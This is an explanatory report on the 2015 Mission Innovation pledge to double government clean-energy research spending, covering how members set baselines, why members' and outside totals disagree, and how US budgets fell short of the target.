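# The Mission Innovation pledge to double clean-energy research, and how governments kept it

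## What governments promised in Paris in 2015

Twenty governments founded Mission Innovation on 30 November 2015, at the opening of the United Nations climate conference in Paris, and pledged to seek to double their public spending on clean-energy research within five years. They accounted for more than 80 percent of the world's public spending on such research, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Most of them missed the target, though the members' own figures and independent data differ on how much spending rose. The group dropped the doubling goal when it renewed itself in 2021. The pledge is relevant to current proposals for international pledges to fund AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because it set a numerical target that can be compared with governments' later budgets.

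Research spending means public money for research and development. Some sources also include demonstration projects, the first large plants that show whether a technology works outside the laboratory. A member's baseline is the yearly amount it declared as its starting point and agreed to try to double. The usual outside check on both is data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects governments' energy research budgets and sorts them into common technology categories. Its figures include demonstration wherever governments report it, as the IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* explains.

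### Why governments pay for energy research

A company that invents a cheaper solar cell cannot capture the full value of its invention, because rivals learn from it, other industries use its ideas, and the slower warming benefits people who never bought the cell. King, Browne and colleagues (2015) argued in *A Global Apollo Programme to Combat Climate Change* that private firms have two reasons to spend less on clean-energy research than society would want: a stable climate and new knowledge are both public goods.

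The returns also come late. In *Energy Innovation*, a paper released on the day of the Paris launch, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates (2015) gave the example of Rudolf Diesel, who invented his engine in the late nineteenth century and died in 1913, well before it became common. A patent usually lasts twenty years, and Gates told MIT Technology Review that inventors have the least incentive when a technology takes longer than that to spread. Company budgets are consistent with this argument. American drug companies put 20 percent of their revenue into research and development in 2010, information technology companies 15 percent, and energy companies 0.23 percent. King and colleagues found that the big makers of solar and wind equipment spent a higher share, though still under 2 percent of sales. They traced 10 of the 16 major advances in solar cell efficiency to government and university programmes.

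None of this shows how much a government should spend. In *Remarks Announcing the Mission Innovation Initiative in Le Bourget, France*, Obama (2015) conceded that there is no direct correlation between money and the speed of invention, but argued that more people with more resources would probably find an answer sooner.

Public spending on energy research in the IEA's member countries has fallen from 0.1 percent of GDP after the oil shocks of the 1970s to about half that share today, according to the IEA. Budgets fell sharply through the 1980s as governments retreated from nuclear research after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to the OECD's *A familiar crisis, a familiar mistake* (2026). Energy's share of all public research money fell from 11 percent in the early 1980s to 4 percent by the time King and colleagues wrote. They estimated that governments worldwide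 spent about $6 billion a year on research into renewables, clean vehicles, storage and transmission, or nearly $15 billion when nuclear fission, bioenergy, energy efficiency and carbon capture were included. Subsidies for producing renewable energy came to $101 billion.

In 2009 the leaders of the Major Economies Forum, a group of large emitters, had already promised to raise public research spending on low-carbon technology "with a view to doubling such investments by 2015" (declaration reproduced by The American Presidency Project). Hannon (2016) found in *Mission Impossible?*, a University of Strathclyde policy brief, that energy research spending by twelve governments that later joined Mission Innovation fell by almost a third, or $5.5 billion, between 2009 and 2013. His figures include fossil-fuel research, so they do not measure the 2009 promise exactly, but they make a doubling of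 low-carbon spending unlikely.

### A rival design, and how the doubling won

In mid-2015 a group of British scientists, economists and former officials proposed a different pledge, the Global Apollo Programme. Governments that joined would each spend an average of 0.02 percent of GDP a year on it from 2016 to 2025. The money would go to renewables, storage and transmission, where King and colleagues saw far too little research, and not to nuclear power or carbon capture. The target was for new renewable plants that could supply power around the clock to cost less than new coal plants, in sunny regions by 2020 and worldwide from 2025. A committee of some 20 technologists and business people, based alongside the IEA in Paris, would publish a yearly roadmap of the breakthroughs still needed, as the semiconductor industry had done since the 1990s. The proposers set the programme's size by spreading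 the cost of the American moon programme, about $150 billion in current dollars, over ten years. That came to $15 billion a year, or 0.02 percent of world GDP, which they called a minimum.

A pledge to double spending requires the largest increases, relative to GDP, from the countries that already spend the most. Hannon calculated that since 1997 Japan had spent $828 on energy research for every million dollars of its GDP, the United States $306 and the United Kingdom $110. Doubling from those levels would take Japan to about $1,660 and Britain to $220. Britain could then keep its promise and still spend less, relative to GDP, than the United States did before the pledge. The Apollo formula, a fixed share of GDP, comes to $200 per million for every country, though it covers fewer technologies. Hannon doubted that members already spending heavily would go on doubling while others contributed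 much less. Still, a doubling was probably easier to sign, because governments did not have to negotiate over which of them were behind.

The Apollo proposal featured in the G7 leaders' declaration of June 2015, according to Rees, King and colleagues (2015), in *A Global Apollo Programme To Combat Climate Change*. The pledge to double research spending had a different origin, which Davenport and Wingfield, in *A peek into how governments and industries meet*, reconstructed for the New York Times from more than a dozen interviews. In January 2015 President Obama visited the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi. Modi told him that India needed new electricity to bring people out of poverty and that coal was the cheapest source. He said India would use clean energy if breakthroughs made it cheap. Obama's staff began to think about a coalition of governments that would spend more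 on research. In June Gates met the French president, François Hollande, and urged him to put energy innovation near the top of the Paris agenda. Hollande and Obama both thought Gates could help win Modi over to a climate deal. In September Hollande invited Gates and Modi to meet in New York, and Modi came up with the name Mission Innovation.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for Mission Innovation. Rees and colleagues call it Gates's initiative, while the Action Plan it adopted in 2017 attributes the launch to the United States, India and France. Obama thanked Modi and Gates as two of the driving forces.

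Gates also organised the private counterpart, the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, a group of 28 investors from ten countries that included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Gates and other members agreed to put at least $2 billion into clean-energy start-ups, half of it from Gates. The coalition aimed to support projects between the laboratory result and a product that ordinary investors will finance, a stage where projects often fail for lack of money. It was legally separate from the governments' group, but Davenport and Wingfield report that Gates set a condition that the investors would put no money into a country whose government did not join. In his own paper, Gates put this less strictly, writing that the coalition would "focus" on countries that commit to expanding their research funding. Under either version, a government could qualify for investment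 by making the pledge, before it had increased its research budget.

Early critics included Joe Romm, a former Energy Department official. He granted that countries underinvest in research, but said that breakthroughs would take too long to matter for the climate.

### The Joint Launch Statement, clause by clause

Mission Innovation's founding text, the Joint Launch Statement, is a few paragraphs long. Its one-sentence pledge is that each participating country "will seek to double" its clean-energy research and development investment over five years.

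"Seek to" commits a government only to try, so one that asked its parliament for the money and was refused could fairly say it had kept its promise. The publicity was less precise. The White House wrote that the twenty countries "are committing to double" their investment, but that the US government "will seek to double" its own. Obama also used "seek" when he spoke in Paris.

Each country pledged to double its own spending, and the statement contains no collective total. The totals that journalists quoted came from adding up the members' figures, so no single government was answerable for them.

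The pledge to double spending applies to "governmental and/or state-directed" money. This includes research by state-owned companies, or by others under government instruction, as well as research funded from ministry budgets. The wording suits economies in which the state acts through companies it owns. The IEA notes that funds from such companies make up a significant share of its total for China. But the statement does not define "state-directed", and outsiders can look up a line in a national budget more easily than a company's research budget.

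The launch text also does not define "clean energy". Hannon read the members' plans as covering almost everything except fossil-fuel plants that release their carbon dioxide unchecked, and even fossil research counted if it made the fuel cleaner or more efficient. The boundary between research and demonstration was just as loose. The launch text refers only to research and development, and Hannon took it to exclude demonstration. But the White House described an American portfolio running from basic research to demonstration, and Mission Innovation later restated the pledge as covering "research, development and demonstration" in a history of its first five years. One large demonstration plant can cost more than many laboratory programmes, so counting or excluding demonstration can determine whether a budget appears to double.

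The pledge to double spending "over five years" did not specify a starting year. Each member still had to set the scope of its programme, a baseline and base year, the amount of its increase and the date for reaching it, according to *Accelerating the Clean Energy Revolution* (Marlay, 2016), a presentation by a US Energy Department official. The United States chose its 2016 fiscal year as the base and 2021 as its target year. The European Union used its average for 2013 to 2015, a little under €1 billion a year, and aimed for almost €2 billion in 2020, according to a European Commission text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Averaging reduces the effect of an unusual year, including a low one that a government could otherwise choose as its baseline.

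The statement is firmer on reporting. Each country "commits to provide, on an annual basis, transparent, easily-accessible information" about its research efforts. The stated purposes are openness, finding partners for joint work and helping private investors decide, but not checking whether members kept the pledge. The statement sets no common format and names no auditor, so each member chose what to count in the spending figure it submitted each year. The 2017 Action Plan asked members to gather statistics "efficiently and flexibly" and to draw as much as possible on existing sources such as the IEA.

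The remaining provisions let each government choose how to meet the pledge, with a portfolio that "reflects national priorities". Members would build technology roadmaps and work closely with the private sector, and they "may" pursue joint research. By 2017 the Action Plan stated that each member "acts independently to design and honour" its commitments. A country could spend all or none of the increase on nuclear power, and two countries could fund the same work.

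Nothing in the statement was legally binding, and a member that fell short faced no penalty. Leggett (2015), in *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy*, a note for the US Congress written the day after the launch, described Mission Innovation as related to the climate agreement then under negotiation in Paris but not part of it. After the Paris Agreement was reached, Hannon also distinguished between that binding treaty and Mission Innovation, a voluntary arrangement. The only remaining pressure on governments to keep their word came from the yearly publication of figures, which could embarrass those that did poorly.

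### The arithmetic

Spending that grows at a constant rate must rise by about 14.9 percent a year to double in five years, because 1.149⁵ ≈ 2. A budget of 100 goes to 115, 132, 152, 174 and then 200. A government that holds its budget flat for the first two years must raise it by 26 percent in each of the remaining three. The statement does not mention inflation. If prices rise 2 percent a year, a budget that doubles in cash terms buys about 81 percent more.

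Energy research spending in Hannon's twelve countries had doubled within five years only once before, between 1976 and 1980, when governments were frightened about oil supplies and tripled their fossil-fuel research. The next doubling took from 1997 to 2009.

The sums changed within months. Launch publicity, such as the UN climate secretariat's notice *Mission Innovation* (UNFCCC, 2015), had the founders' combined spending rising from $10 billion to $20 billion a year. When ministers met in San Francisco in June 2016, the figures became $15 billion and $30 billion, with the higher one to be reached by 2021. Marlay's slides, from a few weeks before that meeting, explain most of the change. Officials had put together the $10 billion figure, a "rough estimate", from IEA data and, for countries outside the IEA, from survey data by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance. It covered spending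 in 2014, left out overheads and had no figure for two of the countries. Marlay expected a better number once members reported their own spending.

They did so in San Francisco, each using its own definition. The European Union had joined by then, which accounts for roughly a billion dollars of the difference. Much of the rest probably came from wider definitions and from filling gaps in the launch figures, since few budgets can have grown by half in six months. The American figure rose from "more than $5 billion" at the launch to a baseline of $6.4 billion, and part of that may be real growth between one fiscal year and the next. King and colleagues had counted nearly $15 billion worldwide, which also suggests that the launch estimate was low. The larger baseline committed members to finding $15 billion a year of new money, rather than the $10 billion implied at the launch, but the number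 now depended on 21 separate decisions about what to count. If members had doubled their spending from $15 billion at a steady annual rate, they would have spent about $41 billion more over the five years than with flat budgets.

Some governments promised more than a doubling. Mexico's energy minister announced in San Francisco that the country would quadruple its spending (Harvey, 2016, *Mission Innovation Kick Off Hosts New Announcements, Increased Ambition*). Indonesia's minister spoke of a ninefold increase in the press release Mission Innovation (2016) issued at the meeting.

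### The members

Seven of the twenty founders were European (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Norway and Denmark), five came from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), six from Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia) and two from the Gulf (Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). The European Commission joined on behalf of the European Union on 1 June 2016. Finland and the Netherlands followed that November, bringing the total to 23 members, according to Mission Innovation's *Ministers Welcome New Members, Announce Technology Innovation Challenges* (2016). Austria and Morocco joined later. By September 2019 the members were 24 countries and the European Union, according to *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

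By Hannon's count, the IEA had comparable research budgets for only twelve of the 21 members when ministers published their baselines in June 2016. It had none for China, India, Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or the European Union, so outsiders had little to check those members' baselines against.

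## How the spending was counted, and why the totals disagree

By the fourth year of the pledge, members' own reports showed that spending had risen by about 60 percent. ITIF, which worked mainly from IEA data, put the rise over the full five years at 16 percent. The figures differ mostly because they count different countries and different parts of each budget, but the 16 percent also depends on a questionable averaging method.

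### From baseline to yearly report

Members used different baselines. Canada used its 2014–15 financial year, Japan its 2016 financial year, and Sweden its average for 2013 to 2015. Italy aimed to double its 2013 spending by 2021, a period of eight years rather than the five in the pledge.

After setting its baseline and scope, each member submitted a spending figure every year, along with an account of its policies. Members submitted their first figures before the ministers' meeting of June 2016, then updated them that November and again before each yearly meeting. The Secretariat, a small staff lent by member governments, compiled the submissions in a yearly report. Mission Innovation's *Country Highlights* (2019), which covers 24 members, explains in its introduction that the baselines of IEA countries often included only part of what those countries reported to the IEA.

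The Secretariat converted every amount to dollars at a single set of exchange rates, so currency movements did not affect the measured growth. It did not adjust for inflation. It labelled the figures "first year", "second year" and "third year", but these labels referred to different years in different countries. For example, 2018 was Austria's first year and Italy's third. By May 2019, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had supplied spending figures for only one year after their baselines. The United States described its programmes but gave no spending figures.

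An annex to the 2019 edition sorts the spending by technology, using the IEA's categories. Seven members (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates) put everything under "unallocated". Another six (Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Commission) broke down their later spending but not their baselines. For these 13 members, outsiders could not tell which technologies had gained funding since the pledge. A zero in the tables could mean that a member spent nothing on a technology or that it had not reported a figure.

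Many of the figures were also provisional. The European Commission's total for 2018 left out projects it had not yet signed, and Italy estimated that its last two entries covered about 80 percent of what it had spent. Both omissions would make growth look smaller than it was. Norway corrected its previous submission, which had overstated one agency's funding.

### What members could leave out

The notes that members attached to their own returns show how much the scope varied.

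| Member | What it chose to count |
|---|---|
| Australia | Research and development, but not demonstration |
| Austria | For the baseline, only the flagship projects in its national energy research programmes |
| Brazil | Research that regulators require private energy companies to fund, plus public bank finance |
| France | No nuclear research; basic research from the first year after the baseline |
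| Germany | Grants for projects, but not the core funding of research institutes or nuclear safety research |
| India | Direct project costs, but not the salaries of permanent scientists |
| Sweden | Only long-term research on topics that researchers propose |
| United Kingdom | No basic research in the baseline |

A member that leaves out the same kind of spending every year does not exaggerate its growth. France spent about €500 million a year on nuclear research, more than its entire baseline of €440 million, but it stated that this money was not part of its pledge. Growth can be distorted when the scope changes after the baseline. France's reported spending rose from €440 million to €502 million in the first year, when it began to include basic research, then fell in each of the next two years, to €471 million. France still appeared to be 7 percent above its baseline, although its spending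 on the wider scope had fallen by 6 percent. The British figures may have a similar break, since the yearly amounts draw on the country's full return to the IEA and the baseline does not.

A narrow baseline also makes doubling cheap. Suppose a government spends 100 a year on clean-energy research and declares 20 of it as its baseline. It can double its declared spending by adding 20, which increases its total clean-energy research budget by 20 percent. It can also do this with no new money, by moving 20 from programmes it does not count to programmes it does.

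Some real baselines were about this narrow. Sweden's was 134 million kronor, while its energy agency's research and innovation programme had a budget of about 1.5 billion kronor in 2018. Italy declared €222 million when, according to ITIF, it was spending about €400 million, so doubling the declared amount alone would have raised its total spending by a little over half.

The Secretariat did its own check in a footnote to its review of the first phase (Mission Innovation, 2021), comparing the figures that eight members reported to it with those they reported to the IEA. Pledge-related money made up "up to 70%" of their public energy research budgets. The footnote does not name the eight, and "up to" suggests that 70 percent was the highest share, not the typical one. A member at that level that doubled its pledge-related spending and held everything else flat would raise its total energy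 research budget by 70 percent. The Secretariat added that several members had left out technologies that the IEA classes as low-carbon, such as nuclear power and carbon capture.

ClearPath, an American energy policy group, wrote that some baselines were significantly lower than actual spending, which allowed "a certain amount of gaming of the system". It added that some countries counted demonstration projects and others did not, and it wanted members to agree on common definitions. ITIF called the partial baselines a "sleight of hand" that let governments take credit for research they were already funding.

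Neither group showed that a particular government had moved money around to reach its target. Their evidence is that baselines were smaller than budgets, which members acknowledged in their notes. A ministry could have an ordinary reason for a narrow pledge, such as controlling only some of the programmes, but the rules did make a narrow pledge easier to keep. By ITIF's account, the United States was the only member that pledged its full clean-energy research budget, which made its promise the hardest to keep.

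### How the IEA counts the same budgets

The IEA applies one classification to every country's budget. *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2020) covers central and federal governments and state-owned companies. Its low-carbon total includes energy efficiency, renewables, nuclear power, carbon capture, hydrogen and fuel cells, electricity networks and storage, and research that cuts across these fields. It excludes all other work on coal, oil and gas.

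This definition is wider than many members' own and narrower than some. It includes nuclear research, which France left out, but excludes research on cleaner coal, which China counted. For IEA members, the treatment of fossil-fuel research hardly matters, because low-carbon technologies accounted for $20.4 billion of the $21.5 billion they spent on energy research in 2019.

The IEA also adjusts its series for inflation and converts currencies at purchasing power parities, which account for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. A budget that only keeps pace with prices therefore shows no growth in the IEA figures but does show growth in the country's own return.

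The IEA figures have weak points too. The agency had to estimate spending by the United States, the largest budget in the group, for 2016 to 2019. It placed almost half of the 2019 estimate under cross-cutting research because it could not break the money down further. Its figures for Japan include the environment ministry's spending, about $0.4 billion, only from 2018, so part of the apparent growth from 2017 to 2018 is a change in coverage. Single demonstration projects can also distort the trend. A floating wind farm, for example, added $242 million to Norway's renewables budget in 2019.

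The agency estimates spending by countries outside its membership, including China, from public sources and revises the estimates over time. With these estimates included, it put the world's public spending on low-carbon energy research at about $25.4 billion in 2019, after growth in every year since 2016. Spending therefore did rise while the pledge was running, though the size of the increase is disputed.

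### The collective totals side by side

Mission Innovation published several totals from its members' own returns, and outsiders published others. Gallagher and Myslikova, of the Climate Policy Lab at Tufts University, gave a figure in *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* in September 2020. ITIF made one calculation in 2019, and its president, Atkinson (2023), made another in *Mission Innovation, Phase 2*, after the first phase had ended.

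| Source | Who is counted | Period | Result | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own returns, as quoted by ITIF | Members that reported; no United States | Baseline to 2018 or latest year | $4.6 billion a year more | Fixed exchange rates, inflation not removed |
| ITIF, from IEA data | Members, with the United States | 2015 to 2018 | $2.6 billion a year more, about 13% | Constant 2018 prices, purchasing power parities |
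| Gallagher and Myslikova | Member governments | From 2015 | "Almost 40%" | Not stated |
| Mission Innovation, March 2021 | 18 members; no United States | Baseline to fourth year | $8.1 billion to $13 billion, about 60% | Dollars, price basis not stated |
| Mission Innovation, on its first five years | Not stated | To the end of 2020 | $5.8 billion a year more; $18 billion cumulatively | Dollars, price basis not stated |
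| Atkinson, mainly from IEA data | 20 countries and blocs; no China or India | 2015 to 2020 | 16% as printed, 27% on the totals | Constant 2022 prices, purchasing power parities |

The 18-member total cannot include the United States. It starts at $8.1 billion and must include China, because the Secretariat credited China with almost 40 percent of the increase. But China's baseline of $3.8 billion and the American baseline of $6.4 billion add up to $10.2 billion. The individual baselines in *Country Highlights* also suggest that the United States was left out. India showed no baseline, and those of the other members except the United States add up to $8.5 billion, close to the total's starting figure. Adding the American baseline gives $14.9 billion, almost exactly the $15 billion that ministers announced in 2016.

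The 60 percent growth therefore covers governments that accounted for little more than half of the original baseline. If American spending had stayed flat, the same $4.9 billion increase would have been a 34 percent rise for the 18 members and the United States combined. If American spending grew by the 36 percent that Atkinson calculates, the combined rise was about 50 percent. The second figure is rough, because Atkinson adjusts for inflation and the governments' own returns do not. The group did not come near to doubling its spending in either case.

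China, the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom together supplied about two-thirds of the increase, with the last three supplying 9 percent each.

### The $5.8 billion and the $18 billion

Mission Innovation's closing figures for its first phase, $5.8 billion and $18 billion, are easy to confuse. Yearly spending had risen by $5.8 billion by the fifth year, and this is the figure to compare with the pledge, which called for another $15 billion a year. The $18 billion is the total extra spending over the five years. The two figures are consistent, because an increase that grows evenly to $5.8 billion in the fifth year adds up to $17.4 billion.

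The group repeated the larger number at its 2021 ministerial meeting, according to Mission Innovation (2021), but that number is less than half of the roughly $41 billion that a steady doubling would have added. ITIF's *2022 global index* (2022) calculated that cumulative spending by 2020 would have been over $50 billion higher if every member had doubled its spending. This estimate is probably higher than $41 billion because it starts from whole research budgets rather than the baselines members chose.

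Mission Innovation printed no baseline beside the $5.8 billion figure, and the percentage depends on which baseline is used. The figure is 39 percent of the original $15 billion, but 68 percent of the $8.5 billion that members other than the United States and India declared.

Gallagher and Myslikova's "almost 40%" is close to the lower of these percentages, though they did not explain how they arrived at it. Their article also compares American and Chinese spending, so their total probably includes both countries, which would help explain why it lies between the Secretariat's 60 percent and ITIF's results. They accepted that members had missed the target but still judged the pledge a success. They also asked the Secretariat to define how members should calculate and disclose research by state-owned companies, which the founding statement, five years earlier, had allowed them to count.

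### $4.6 billion or $2.6 billion

The largest publicised gap between members' own returns and the IEA data appeared in 2019. At that year's ministerial meeting, the chair announced that members were investing $4.6 billion a year above their baselines. This matches the returns, in which the 22 members that reported both a baseline and later spending show a combined increase of $4.63 billion by their latest year. In the IEA data, ITIF found an increase of only $2.6 billion, from just over $20 billion in 2015 to $22.7 billion in 2018. It estimated that spending should have risen by $9 billion by then to be on course to double, so even the members' own figures showed only about half the increase needed.

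ITIF attributed the $2 billion gap between the IEA total and the governments' own returns to partial baselines. Those probably contributed, but the IEA total also includes US spending, which the returns leave out.

China matters more. It accounted for $2.6 billion of the $4.6 billion, and ITIF classed $1.2 billion of that as fossil-fuel research without carbon capture, which international definitions of low-carbon energy do not normally include. If ITIF's lower total includes only China's low-carbon research, this $1.2 billion explains more than half of the gap. But the IEA database that ITIF used as its check covers 16 member countries and the European Union, not China. If the lower total leaves China out, it should be compared with the spending the other members reported, which rose by about $2 billion, less than the IEA figure. ITIF's comparison is good evidence that members were far behind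 schedule, but weaker evidence that they overstated their spending.

### Working through ITIF's 16 percent

Atkinson reported in 2023 that public spending on clean-energy research, development and demonstration had risen by only 16 percent during the first phase. His table, which covers 20 countries and blocs, gives total spending of $21,083 million in 2015 and $26,798 million in 2020. That is a rise of 27 percent, but the table lists the change as 16 percent.

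The 16 percent is the average of the percentage changes in the 20 rows, which add up to 323 (323 divided by 20 is 16.15). Every row has the same weight, so Chile's fall from $13 million to $6 million pulls the average down by more than the American increase of $2.4 billion pushes it up. Such an average can show how the typical member performed. It does not measure how much more money went into research, although Atkinson's text presents it that way.

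His table of spending as a share of GDP has a similar problem. The average share rose 8 percent, from 0.0469 percent to 0.0507 percent, but the table lists the change as 14 percent, which is close to the average of the changes in the rows.

The number of members is also inconsistent. Atkinson writes of 19 members with data, but the table has 20 rows. His endnotes list 23 countries and the European Union as members, which leaves 19 after excluding the five he names as having no data: China, India, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The extra row is Belgium, which he does not list as a member.

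Spain is on his list and in the table, but neither *Country Highlights* nor the joint statement Mission Innovation (2021) issued at its renewal lists it as a member. Without both countries, total spending still grows by 27 percent, but the average of the rows falls to about 15 percent. The total is the more robust measure because it barely depends on whether two small budgets belong in the table.

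Even 27 percent is a long way from doubling, so Atkinson's main conclusion still holds after the correction. The figure also depends heavily on the United States, which accounts for 43 percent of the increase. The country stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015, though Atkinson notes that some American data are available from the US Energy Information Administration. Without the United States, the increase is 23 percent. The figure also omits China's reported growth, which would raise it by an amount that depends on how much of the Chinese return one accepts.

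### Who doubled

The Secretariat's March 2021 review listed Chile, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom as having already reached their targets. Mission Innovation later added Canada. Atkinson counted only the United Kingdom as having met its target by the deadline, though he noted that Spain reached its target in 2021 and France in 2022.

| Member that Mission Innovation lists as having doubled | Change from 2015 to 2020 in Atkinson's table |
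|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +113% |
| Canada | +56% |
| Netherlands | +54% |
| Japan | +15% |
| Norway | −1% |
| Chile | −52% |

These differences arise mainly because the two sources count different spending. Mission Innovation's list shows whether a government doubled the part of its budget that it had chosen to count, while Atkinson's table covers everything the IEA classes as clean-energy research. The launch statement referred to each country's clean-energy research investment without limiting it to selected programmes, which favours the wider measure. But members were free to define their own scope, and a government that doubled its declared baseline did what the group had asked. Inflation cannot explain the differences. If prices rise 2 percent a year, doubling a budget in cash terms over five years is a real increase of 81 percent, and even Canada and the Netherlands fall well short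 of that.

Mexico is missing from both lists. It reported that its spending roughly tripled in the first year, from 361 million pesos to 1,104 million, and slipped to 946 million in the second. ITIF also found an increase in the IEA data, where Mexican spending rose by 341 percent between 2015 and 2018, the most of any country it checked. Mexico was no longer a member when the group renewed itself in 2021, and Atkinson left it out of his table because it had become an observer.

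## The United States: the largest budget and a change of government

The United States declared a baseline of $6.4 billion, the largest in Mission Innovation, and aimed to double it to $12.8 billion in fiscal 2021. By 2020 it had raised its spending by 35 to 40 percent. Barack Obama, who made the pledge, wrote only the first of the five budget requests it covered. Donald Trump wrote the other four and proposed deep cuts in each. Congress rejected the cuts every time and increased funding, but only about half as fast as doubling required.

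### The baseline and Obama's request

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2016, the baseline year, began two months before governments launched Mission Innovation. Obama announced the $12.8 billion target in February 2016, in the White House's *President's Budget Proposal to Advance Mission Innovation* (2016).

The Energy Department accounted for 75 percent of the baseline, according to ClearPath, or about $4.8 billion. Eleven other agencies shared the rest. Obama requested $7.7 billion for fiscal 2017, 20 percent above the baseline, and the White House's *Advancing Clean Energy Research and Development in the President's FY 2017 Budget* (2016) lists where most of it would go. The Energy Department would get $5.9 billion, the National Science Foundation $512 million, and NASA $348 million for work such as aircraft that burn less fuel.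 The Agriculture Department would get $106 million for bio-based energy, and four more agencies would share $137 million. That leaves about $0.7 billion for the Defense Department, the Environmental Protection Agency, the nuclear regulator and the Tennessee Valley Authority (a government-owned power company), for which the list gives no amounts.

The United States defined clean energy broadly from the start. The 2017 request included $804 million for nuclear power and $564 million for fossil fuels, mostly for carbon capture. Another $1.8 billion was for basic science, some of it on the earth and its climate. The new money was to go first to early-stage research, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume published with the budget.

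To protect some of the money from the yearly budget vote, Obama proposed "mandatory" spending on top of the $7.7 billion. Such spending continues under a standing law until Congress changes it. The largest mandatory item for a single research agency was $1.85 billion over five years for ARPA-E, which funds energy projects too risky for private investors. With it, ARPA-E would have had about $1 billion in fiscal 2021. But Congress would have had to pass the law first, and ARPA-E's actual budget that year was $427 million.

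### Why the pledge did not bind Congress

A president can only propose a budget, which the White House sends to Congress each winter or spring. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate then divide the available money among twelve bills. The Energy and Water Development bill funds the Energy Department, along with dams, canals and nuclear weapons. NASA, the Agriculture Department and most of the other agencies in the American baseline get their money from other bills. Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill, and the president must sign it. ITIF's *Trump Budget Would Slam the Brakes on Energy Innovation* (2020) explains that the leaders of each chamber decide how much goes to each bill, so even a committee that wants more energy research may not have the money for it.

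Congress also passes laws that authorise a programme and recommend how much to spend on it, but the programme gets no money until Congress appropriates it. The Energy Act of 2020 recommended $405 million for the Energy Department's programme to build new types of nuclear reactor. *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Peterson, 2021) reports that Congress appropriated $250 million for it in the same package of legislation.

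Doubling the budget therefore required five consecutive appropriations from Congress, which had made no pledge in Paris. Obama kept his promise by submitting his budget request. The pledge was not written into American law, so Trump was free to request less.

Congress had already doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, in the five years from 1998 to 2003. *Energizing America* (2020), a book from ITIF and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, attributes the long growth in health research to a consensus between the parties, with presidents and committees often trying to outbid one another. But Congress cut the institutes' budget in real terms over the four years after the doubling, and universities had to dismiss researchers they had just hired. Mission Innovation's pledge likewise set a target for the fifth year but made no provision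 for funding after that.

### Five budgets

Congress had not finished the 2017 budget when Obama left office. Ambrose (2017) reported in *Final FY17 Appropriations*, written for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that the final agreement in spring 2017 "largely rejected" his increases. Obama had asked for 22 percent more for ARPA-E and the four Energy Department offices that do applied research. Congress gave them 3 percent more. The largest of the four, the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, had requested an increase of $825 million and received $17 million. If the other agencies did no better, the United States was well behind after one year and would have had to raise spending by 18 percent a year for the next four years to keep its pledge.

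Trump's first full request, for fiscal 2018, would have cut the renewables office by almost 70 percent and closed ARPA-E. Six Republican senators, including the chairs of the two committees responsible for the Energy Department, had written to ask him to keep funding its research. The House committee accepted much of the request, proposing $1,204 million for the renewables office, while the Senate committee proposed $1,937 million, according to the American Geosciences Institute. The final law gave the office $2,322 million, more than either committee had proposed. The table shows funding over the five years for that office, ARPA-E and the department's energy research as a whole. Amounts are in cash terms, and the renewables office's budget includes some grants that are not research, such as money to insulate poor families' homes.

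| Fiscal year | President's request for the renewables office | What Congress gave it | What Congress gave ARPA-E | Energy Department's energy research, change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (baseline) | | $2,073m | $291m | |
| 2017 | $2,898m (Obama) | $2,090m | $306m | +3% |
| 2018 | $636m (Trump) | $2,322m | $353m | +14% |
| 2019 | Deep cuts to energy research (Trump) | $2,379m | $366m | +5% |
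| 2020 | Deep cuts to energy research (Trump) | $2,790m | $425m | +11% |
| 2021 | $720m (Trump) | $2,862m | $427m | Mostly level |

The office's figures for 2018 to 2021 come from the Congressional Research Service's *DOE Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy*. The percentages for 2018 to 2020 come from ITIF. The 3 percent for 2017 covers only ARPA-E and the four applied offices. For 2018, the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* gives 12.9 percent rather than ITIF's 14 percent, a difference too small to matter here.

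Members of both parties resisted the cuts. In one House debate, Republican Paul Gosar proposed removing ARPA-E's funding. Mike Simpson, the Republican in charge of the department's budget in the House, opposed him and said it was not lawmakers' job to be "lemmings for the administration". Gosar lost by 123 votes to 295, according to AIP. In 2020 the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, Mike Enzi, declined to hold a hearing on Trump's request.

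That request, for fiscal 2021, would have cut the department's applied energy programmes by 44 percent, from $5.4 billion to $3.0 billion. ITIF called it the largest single-year cut ever proposed for them. Holt and Clark (2021) record in *Energy and Water Development* that Congress did not adopt the cuts to energy research. Congress added little money, however. Its agreement with the White House limited growth in most non-military spending to 1 percent that year, so a large increase for energy would have had to come out of other programmes. American spending was supposed to reach the pledge's target of $12.8 billion that same year.

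Over the five years, the renewables office's budget grew by 38 percent, ARPA-E's by 47 percent, the nuclear office's by 53 percent and the fossil office's by 19 percent. Their combined budget rose from just under $4.0 billion to about $5.5 billion, an increase of 39 percent before adjusting for inflation. The nuclear office's growth, the largest of the four, fit the Trump administration's stated preferences, though the administration had asked to cut that office's budget too. In 2020, Congress put $160 million into two demonstration reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

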